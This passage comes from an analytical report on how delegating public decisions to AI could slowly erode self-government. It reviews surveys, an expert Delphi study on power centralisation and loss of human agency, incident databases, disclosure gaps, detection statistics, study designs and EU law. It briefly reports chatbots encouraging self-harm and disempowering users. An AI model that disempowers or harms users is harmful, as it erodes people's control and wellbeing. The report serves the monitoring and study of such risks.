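They tested this on 1,198 people from an online panel in the UK, selected to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three descriptions of how a country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. Participants then rated statements such as "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government."

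| Version | What it describes (tax example) | Feeling of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | Slow checks by hand, occasional mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | Checks in seconds, faster refunds, lower costs | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | Too few experts remain to correct the AI | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus contestability | Staff approve its decisions unread, and AI reviews the first appeal | 5.36 |
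| AI with benefits, plus assessability | The manufacturer keeps the criteria secret | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, as the researchers had predicted. It also made people feel less in control, which the researchers had made no prediction about. Both effects appeared in all three subject areas. Descriptions that also included a problem lowered trust below its level for human officials and increased the feeling of lost control by 1.2 to 1.3 points.

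The gain in trust may come mostly from better service rather than from AI. The human office in the experiment is slow and makes mistakes, while the AI office is quick and cheap, and no version described an equally quick human office. The loss of control is harder to explain by better service, which should, if anything, make people feel more in control.

The descriptions of problems are also strongly worded. In the tax example, experts warn that the state is "dangerously dependent" on AI, and the passage on appeals ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Participants might have objected just as much to human officials who hid their criteria and ignored appeals, as the Dutch tax office sometimes did, but the researchers did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike an unaccountable bureaucracy that uses AI, but not how much of that dislike is due to the AI.

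### How much AI people want in government

Wuttke and colleagues also asked whether the state should use "more or less artificial intelligence", or whether the current level was "just right". After reading about human officials, 45.4% wanted more. After reading about AI's benefits, only 23% did, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the scenario had largely met the demand. Between 66% and 71% wanted less AI after reading about one of the problems. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who felt a lack of control after reading about human officials, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

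People whose answers change this much after one added paragraph have probably not made up their minds. The question is also too broad to measure willingness to delegate, because "more AI" could mean software that spots a misplaced decimal point or software that decides who gets bail. A more informative question would specify the decision, who could overrule the system, and the human alternative. Anthis and colleagues came closer by letting people try several policymaking processes before rating them.

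### The AI penalty in deliberation

Cheap, large-scale deliberation depends on people agreeing to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, drawn from a list of 12 that included selecting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly assigned three of the six to AI and three to humans.

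After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in joining such a session. Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Ratings of expected deliberation quality were 0.29 points lower, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call these differences the AI penalty.

The penalty is small, and the survey design could have overstated or understated it. Respondents saw AI and humans alternate, which may have exaggerated the penalty by inviting comparison, since a real invitation would describe only one arrangement. Each description also gave AI a single task, so the penalty may be larger for a system like the Habermas Machine, which does most of a mediator's work.

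The penalty was small or absent among people who thought AI brought large benefits or few risks, or who believed it could develop a personality or a sense of morals. If AI's critics stay away, an assembly could match the population in age and education but still overrepresent people who like AI. Organisers who checked only demographics would not notice. This would matter most when the assembly had to decide something about AI, such as whether to keep its AI mediator.

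Respondents were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most useful contribution. They rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking, a task that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think suits it less. Experience with AI may improve people's attitudes, as it apparently did with the Habermas Machine, but people who decline to take part will not get that experience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also point out that attitudes could worsen if AI takes jobs, or stop mattering once AI seems ordinary.

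### What experts expect

In a Delphi study, researchers collect anonymous ratings and reasons from a group of experts, show everyone the group's answers, let each person revise their own, and then repeat the process. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and sharing reasons helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted from September to November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's comments and AI-written summaries, which made the study a small example of AI-assisted deliberation.

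The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

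Two of the risks are close to the two routes to collective disempowerment that Chan and colleagues describe:

- Power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources in a few groups, came fourth in average severity. It scored 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the exact order means little. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards and 11% with them. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, a share exceeded only by weapons and cyberattacks.
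- Loss of human agency, in which people delegate key decisions or AI reduces their control, was outside the top five for both severity and concern. With pragmatic safeguards, the experts put its chance of catastrophic harm between 5% and 10%.

The study was poorly suited to measuring slow harm, so these results may not show that experts worry more about someone seizing power than about everyone gradually losing it. Its five-year horizon would capture little of a loss that takes 20 years. The severity scale, reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, has a column for democratic norms that includes election interference, voter suppression and authoritarian takeover. No level clearly describes a public that still votes but no longer deliberates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual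 social change.

The 18% figure also covers outcomes other than the loss of self-government, because harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", among other outcomes. The researchers told experts to rate severity by whichever type of harm reached the highest level. One expert defended the probability of severe harm from power centralisation by estimating what investors would lose if large companies squeezed out AI start-ups.

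The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is. For power centralisation, the 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers must have varied far more. If all 80 people who claimed expertise in the subject answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Since the average was only 18%, some experts must have answered well above 50%, and many were probably close to zero. The experts agreed more about who would suffer, and reached a consensus that users of AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

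Saeri and colleagues state that the probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Peter Slattery, a member of the core research team, similarly told MIT Sloan: "We’re not saying these things are definitely going to happen." However, the headline in MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if the researchers had measured a property of the risks.

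The panel's numbers are best treated as opinion. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and people who choose that career may be more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a strong record did.

The ratings also partly reflect arguments the experts already knew. One expert justified a 10% chance of catastrophe from lost agency by citing Kulveit and colleagues' theory of "gradual disempowerment". Saeri and colleagues draw on the same theory when they discuss why some risks would persist despite safeguards. The ratings are therefore evidence that some specialists find the theory persuasive, but they add little to the evidence that it is true.

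### Feeling in control and being in control

Perceived control can change while actual control stays the same. The survey typically took a few minutes and did not change the British participants' power over their government, yet different descriptions of AI produced answers more than a point apart. Many participants also felt a lack of control after reading about human officials, so the questions evidently measure general discontent with politics as well as reactions to AI.

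People can have more control than they feel they have. If a benefits office introduced an AI system that gave written reasons and made appeals easier, claimants could overturn more bad decisions than before. But if they reacted like the British participants, many would feel less in control just from learning that the office used AI.

People can also feel in control when they are not, which is harder to detect because nobody complains. A satisfaction survey would probably have found nothing wrong among the cabinet members who approved the incomplete Robodebt proposal or the Claude users who liked potentially disempowering conversations.

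Perceived control matters because people act on it. Someone who thinks voting is pointless may stop voting and lose influence they had, while someone else may join a protest and gain some. Researchers need to measure both perceived and actual control. For example, they can ask claimants whether they feel able to challenge a decision, then check how many know where to appeal and how many appeals succeed.

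### What repeated surveys would add

A single survey cannot show erosion, because erosion is a decline over time. Wuttke and colleagues expect "failure by success", in which efficient AI wins public support, governments use more of it, and its problems then become visible and destroy that support. They described these expected problems to people in the present, which tests how people react to the news today. After ten years of AI in government, people might react more strongly, or might have stopped noticing the problems.

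Comparing heavy and light users of AI in one survey would not solve the problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, people who already felt powerless might be more inclined to let software decide for them.

Researchers can follow a trend by asking a new sample the same questions every year, but a stable average may hide large changes among individuals. If half the population feels in control in both 2027 and 2030, perhaps nobody changed, or perhaps a fifth of the population lost the feeling while another fifth gained it. A panel survey, which questions the same people each time, can distinguish between these cases. It can also show whether people began delegating decisions to algorithms before or after they felt less in control.

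Panels can also detect slow changes sooner. Suppose the feeling of lost control rises by 0.03 points a year. At that rate, it would take 12 years to rise as much as it did after the favourable description of AI. The effect sizes in the British experiment imply a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. With a new sample of 1,200 people each year, the change would exceed the margin of error after about four years. If the same 1,200 people answered each year, and their answers correlated at 0.7 between years, it would take a little over two years.

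Panels lose members, however. The Delphi study lost 21% of its experts over three rounds, and people who feel powerless may be especially likely to abandon a survey about politics, which would make the remaining panel look too confident. The Delphi study also can't replace a long-running panel. It questioned the same people three times, but it did this within three months and showed them one another's answers, so any changes may reflect persuasion more than events.

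Another difficulty is that people's standards may change with their circumstances. Someone who has gone ten years without seeing a council argue about its budget may consider a yearly online poll plenty of influence and report as much control as ever. Researchers could check for this by giving the panel the same description of a fictional town every year and asking how much control its residents have. If the ratings rose, the panel's standards would have fallen.

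## Methods for detecting slow effects

Opinion surveys are one way to look for a slow loss of self-government. Most other monitoring of AI consists of counting incidents, reading company disclosures and waiting for complaints. These methods work reasonably well for harm with an identifiable date and victim, but much less well for a gradual decline that affects everyone.

### What incident records leave out

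The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository collect public reports of harm from AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) classified 499 incidents from these two sources. Both databases treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be "sudden". Harm that builds up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, is therefore unlikely to appear. The researchers chose not to speculate about which incidents were early signs of slower harm, because the technology changes so fast.

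This gap also affects who appears to be harmed. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the targets of deepfakes. Li and colleagues suspect that cumulative harm, including over-reliance, falls largely on users. If so, the databases make AI look safer for its users than it is. People may also hide unauthorised use of AI at work, so a council officer who secretly uses a chatbot to write every report would probably not appear in either database.

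*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with counting incidents. A raw count combines how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Suppose 1,000 councils use a system, 2% of them have a serious failure, and a tenth of those failures reach the press. The incident database gains two incidents. A few years later, 5,000 councils use a better version, 1% have a serious failure, and a fifth of those failures reach the press. The database now gains ten incidents, even though the failure rate has halved.

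Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how each changes between two periods. They decline to classify the trend if the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100. They tried the method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Using the AI Incident Database, they estimated two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase must come from three reports that each covered many people, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The other nine reports for 2025 concerned individual cases and safety tests. A figure that a company publishes about its own product can thus change the record far more than many separate news stories.

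Even sudden harm can take months to be reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving vehicles. These vehicles are unusually easy to monitor because California requires companies that test them to report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate exposure from the popularity of open-source tools on GitHub. For public decision-making, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of decisions delegated to algorithms, which public bodies would have to log.

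### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these disclosures cover the harm that the companies' AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 and found company filings from before and after 1,901 of them. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

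Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and the centralisation of power. In one of these cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no risk of that type before or afterwards.

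Disclosure is generally improving. The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for social system harms, that share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it. People can sue over privacy violations, but damage to public debate rarely gives any individual a claim. The researchers could not prove this explanation because they had data on what companies disclosed but not on what the incidents cost them. But the same pattern appears within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had already disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social system harms.

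The true gap may be larger for slow effects, because the comparison starts from incident databases and would not count a decline as undisclosed if it never produced an incident.

### Harm without an identifiable victim

Courts usually require claimants to show a personal injury. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) explains why the law therefore fails to address much of the harm from AI. Smuha distinguishes collective harm, the sum of the injuries to members of a group, from societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares. If the police use biased face recognition, the people it misidentifies suffer individual harms, which add up to collective harm. The societal harm also affects everyone else, including people the system never scans, because they live in a society that treats its citizens unequally.

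Smuha names three obstacles to challenging such practices through individual rights:

- Knowledge gap: people may not know that a system affected them, or may be unable to prove it.
- Threshold: each person's loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit.
- Egocentrism: people may accept a practice because it benefits them personally, even if it harms others.

A resident who gets a quick answer from a council's planning assistant illustrates all three. The resident does not know how the assistant affects the council's debates, loses very little personally and likes the service. Smuha adds that societal harm usually appears late and builds up through the actions of many people and organisations, none of whom feels responsible for the total harm. Even the benefits scandals, whose victims knew they had been harmed, took years to surface.

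Smuha proposes adapting to AI three remedies from EU environmental law, which faced a similar problem. Pollution can harm people in other countries and future generations, so the EU does not rely only on individual lawsuits to protect the environment. Before adopting an AI system, public bodies would publish an assessment of its likely effects on democracy and the rule of law and invite comments. An independent agency would monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Anyone could obtain information about a public system, take part in the decision to use it and challenge that decision in court, without having to show personal harm.

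The monitoring agency matters most for detecting slow effects, because an assessment before adoption can only forecast them and a right to sue is of little use without evidence. Smuha admits that the agency would have trouble finding metrics, since damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking interests like the rule of law into measurable parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do.

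Complaints can also reveal more when they are pooled. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system for AI modelled partly on the US system for vaccines, in which patients can report suspected side effects and officials investigate if one kind of report becomes more frequent than usual. One complaint from a claimant who cannot get an explanation from a benefits office proves little, but 300 such complaints in a month suggest a faulty rule. However, the method needs a baseline for comparison, and it cannot detect losses that people do not notice.

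### How long a decline takes to show

Even an agency that measured the right thing would need time to detect a slow decline. In the illustrative model of civic capacity, a community hands over 40% of its decisions and its capacity drifts from 1 towards 0.6. Suppose an agency knows the starting level exactly and measures capacity once a year, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.05. It treats any reading below 0.90, two standard deviations below the start, as a warning. If capacity had not changed, about 2% of readings would fall that low by chance.

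| Years since delegation | True capacity | Decline in standard deviations | Chance of a reading below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 42% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2.1 | 55% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.2 | 89% |

The expected decline first exceeds two standard deviations in year six. Even then, a single reading has only slightly more than an even chance of crossing that threshold, because random error pushes about half of all readings above the true value.

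The agency could detect the decline sooner by averaging all its readings so far. The expected decline in that average would exceed twice the average's own error in year five. Using a larger sample to halve the error would help more, with the expected decline exceeding two standard deviations in year three. The same would be true if capacity faded by 10% a year instead of 5%, so the dates depend heavily on the assumed numbers.

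In practice, the agency probably would not know the starting level exactly. If it had only one reading from before the delegation, with the same error of 0.05, the error in the difference between two readings would be about 0.07. The expected decline would not reach twice that figure until year nine. With no earlier reading, the agency might mistake an already reduced capacity for the normal level.

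Now suppose the warning comes in year six, when capacity has fallen to 0.894, and the community takes back all its decisions at once. Six years later, capacity has risen only to 0.922, about a quarter of what the community lost in the first six years.

The recovery is also harder to confirm than the decline. The whole loss is just over two standard deviations, so the expected rise would take more than 50 years to reach two. A community that saw no improvement after three years might wrongly conclude that the delegation had done no harm, or that the damage was permanent.

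### Study designs that could work

Waiting longer makes a decline easier to see but does not show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers must estimate what would have happened without the system. Five study designs could help them do this.

**Baselines before adoption.** A council that plans to let software draft its budget could first spend two or three years recording how many members question the draft, how many amendments they propose and whether they can explain the main choices. Several readings are better than one because they show whether members were already losing interest. The main threat to the comparison is any other change that coincides with adoption. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, the number of examinations rose sharply just as doctors began using the AI.

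**Staggered roll-outs.** If some councils adopt a system years before others, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among those still waiting from the change among early adopters. Suppose that average attendance at meetings falls from 60 to 48 in councils that adopt in 2027, and from 55 to 50 over the same period in councils that will adopt in 2030. The estimated effect is

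(48 − 60) − (50 − 55) = −7

The main threat is that the two groups would have changed by different amounts anyway. For instance, councils might adopt early because they are short of staff, and the shortage itself might put residents off. Randomizing the order of adoption largely removes this problem.

Comparing new adopters with earlier adopters can hide a slow effect. Suppose that attendance falls by two people a year in every council after it adopts the system. In 2031, new and earlier adopters both lose two people, so the difference between them is zero, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the system did not affect the new adopters. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing adopters only with councils that have not yet adopted the system. If the roll-out takes three years, however, they can then measure only the first three years of the effect.

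**Long-term holdout groups.** Researchers can extend that period by randomly choosing some councils to go without the system for, say, ten years. Comparing many councils also reduces random error. With 20 councils in each group, the decline in the capacity model would exceed twice the error of the difference between groups in year two if measurement error were the only source of variation. Real councils vary for many other reasons, so detecting the decline would take longer.

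The main threat is contamination. Staff in a holdout council may use chatbots privately, and its residents read newspapers that have adapted to AI. Both would make the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small. Keeping the system out of whole regions would limit this, but no holdout within a country can fully measure an effect on national politics. If the system clearly improves services, denying it to the holdouts for ten years may also be hard to justify.

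**Switch-on and switch-off tests.** The experiment on X found an effect only when people switched the algorithm on, so a study that only removes a system can miss changes that persist. A fuller test would randomly assign offices without the system to start using it or continue without it, and offices with the system to stop or continue. The main threat to this test is disruption from the switch itself, since an office that has just lost its software will probably work more slowly even if nobody has lost any skill. Researchers would have to keep measuring for months, because a drop that lasts beyond the first few weeks suggests lost capacity rather than disruption. The switch-on test is more urgent because offices that have never used such a system will become harder to find.

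**Trials without the system.** An institution can also test directly whether its staff can still make decisions without the system. Once a year, a benefits office could give staff a random sample of closed cases to decide without software. Outside assessors would grade the decisions and the reasons for them, without knowing whether they came from staff alone or from the usual process. A council could similarly work out one part of its budget from the original figures. The results would be most useful if the institution had run the same trial before adopting the system.

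The main threat to the validity of these trials is that staff who know the date can prepare, so the results show what they can do with notice rather than in an emergency. Regular trials also maintain staff skills, which is good for the institution but makes its results a poor guide to institutions that never practise. Researchers could reduce both problems by testing a random selection of offices without warning.

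### What to measure

Delegation is much easier to detect than its effects, which take years to appear in the capacity model. A high level of delegation shows where to look for harm but does not prove it. The following indicators cover both delegation and its possible effects.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions delegated | Decisions that take effect before any person has examined the case, divided by all decisions | Trivial decisions count as much as important ones, and private use of AI goes unrecorded |
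| Override rate | Share of the system's recommendations that staff change | A low rate can mean an accurate system or inattentive staff |
| Time to reverse a decision | Days from the first complaint to a correction, both for the individual case and for the rule behind it | People who never complain do not count |
| Ability to give reasons | Share of randomly chosen decisions that the responsible official can explain and justify | The system may write a plausible explanation afterwards |
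| Participation | Number of people who speak or write, how many are doing so for the first time, and how many get an answer | AI agents can inflate the numbers |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Share of decisions that rely on each underlying model, and the time needed to replace it | Different products may run on the same model |

An override rate means little without the system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and staff change 1% of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. An office could measure that share directly by inserting a few cases with known mistakes and counting how many the staff notice, as long as the false results never reach a real claimant.

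One way to measure dependence on suppliers is to square each supplier's share of decisions and add the results, as competition authorities do for market shares. Ten suppliers with equal shares give 0.10, while three with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 0.38. The calculation should count underlying models rather than products.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole societies rather than single institutions. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content people still create. For politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, AI's role in making policy, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

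Some of these measures would reveal a shift that no single council could see, but several are hard to interpret. Tax law was difficult to read long before AI, so complex legislation is a weak sign of lost control. When an employee uses AI, it is hard to separate the AI's share of the output from the employee's. The influence of democratic mechanisms matters most for self-government, but Kulveit and colleagues do not explain how to calculate it. Researchers could count how often government policy changes after a lost vote, a critical consultation or an adverse court ruling, and compare the figures before and after governments adopt AI.

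Chan and colleagues focus on what researchers can learn before deployment. They suggest simulations and small experiments, but warn that finding no harm in these tests does not prove a system safe. This warning applies especially to slow effects, which a short trial would mostly miss.

Chan and colleagues also want metrics for agency, such as how well a system plans or completes real tasks. A regulator could then ban systems above a set threshold from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. The regulator could test a system without waiting for its effects on society to appear. But a threshold would not have stopped Robodebt, which was hardly agentic, and it would miss low-stakes systems whose small effects add up. Agency metrics may be more useful for research. If civic capacity fell faster in councils with more agentic systems than in otherwise similar ones, that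 would be evidence for the concern that Chan and colleagues raised.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes three relevant duties:

- Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.
- Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime.
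- Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns. But the Act defines a serious incident narrowly, and the definition remains in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.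 This definition would not cover a council that gradually stopped debating its budget, though it might cover a benefits system that wrongly accused thousands of people, as a breach of fundamental rights.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses. They also think that providers and the organisations using their systems may be unable to detect diffuse effects themselves, and would depend on reports from the people affected.

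Article 72 is more promising because it requires continuous data, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the law does not specify how to analyse them. It also does not give anyone a mandate to combine or publish the incident reports that different authorities receive under Articles 55 and 73. A provider can see how its product performs, but not whether residents have stopped coming to meetings. A tool that summarises comments for a council probably falls outside the high-risk category, which includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits and systems intended to influence votes.

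The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting under Article 73. On 24 July 2026, the EU published amendments giving companies more time to meet certain obligations, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul Weiss. Even reporting that began in August would have produced only four months of data by December.

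The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering slow effects. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. Article 40 allows approved researchers to obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU.

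Under these rules, harm to public debate counts even if no individual can prove an injury. The rules also give researchers a possible comparison group, because the largest platforms must let users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. But people who choose such a feed may differ from other users, and access to data alone cannot solve that problem. The Act does not require platforms to keep a random group of users off their recommender systems for years. It also does not cover software that a council uses internally.

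*Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), similarly concludes that EU rules focus on illegal content, technical risks and individual harm, while lawful systems can gradually change behaviour across a population. It recommends better access to data and stronger enforcement of existing laws rather than new legislation. These measures may be enough for the largest platforms, where the law already mentions civic discourse. For AI inside public institutions, better enforcement would produce more reports of serious incidents, but the definition of a serious incident would still exclude most slow effects.

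### What monitoring costs

Detecting slow effects can involve surveillance. Measuring delegation means logging how officials use AI, and measuring participation can mean recording who speaks at meetings. A list of residents who often criticise the council could frighten people out of speaking, reducing the participation the council wanted to measure. Removing names only partly solves this, because others can sometimes still work out who the people are. Councils can avoid much of the danger by publishing totals, taking random samples of decisions and using anonymous surveys to ask participants whether they have spoken before.

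In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for early signs of harm from AI. It flagged 575,000. They checked 50 of these by hand and found that 30% were irrelevant. They accepted many false alarms so that the model would miss less, and report that it found 97% of the relevant posts.

That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, whereas about nine in ten of the original posts were unflagged. Adjusting for this gives a figure nearer 80%, but this estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post in the test. Reddit users are also younger, more male and more educated than the general population, so a town could not rely on their posts to learn how its own residents were affected.

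Even accurate indicators produce many false alarms if enough institutions use them. If 500 councils each measured six indicators a year and used the two-standard-deviation rule, about 68 of the 3,000 readings would trigger a warning by chance. Requiring a second, independent reading to confirm each warning would cut these false alarms to one or two, but it would reduce the chance of detecting the capacity model's decline in year six from 55% to 30%. A sensible compromise is to let a single warning trigger a closer study and to require stronger evidence before withdrawing a system that people find useful.

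People can game an indicator once it becomes a target. If managers require staff to override 5% of a system's recommendations, staff can comply by changing unimportant details. A council that wants higher participation can count one-click polls, and an official who must give reasons can ask the system to write them. Inserted errors and unannounced trials are harder to game because staff do not know which cases count. Councils could also publish the results without linking them to pay or budgets. This would reduce the temptation to cheat, but a council that did badly would have less reason to improve.
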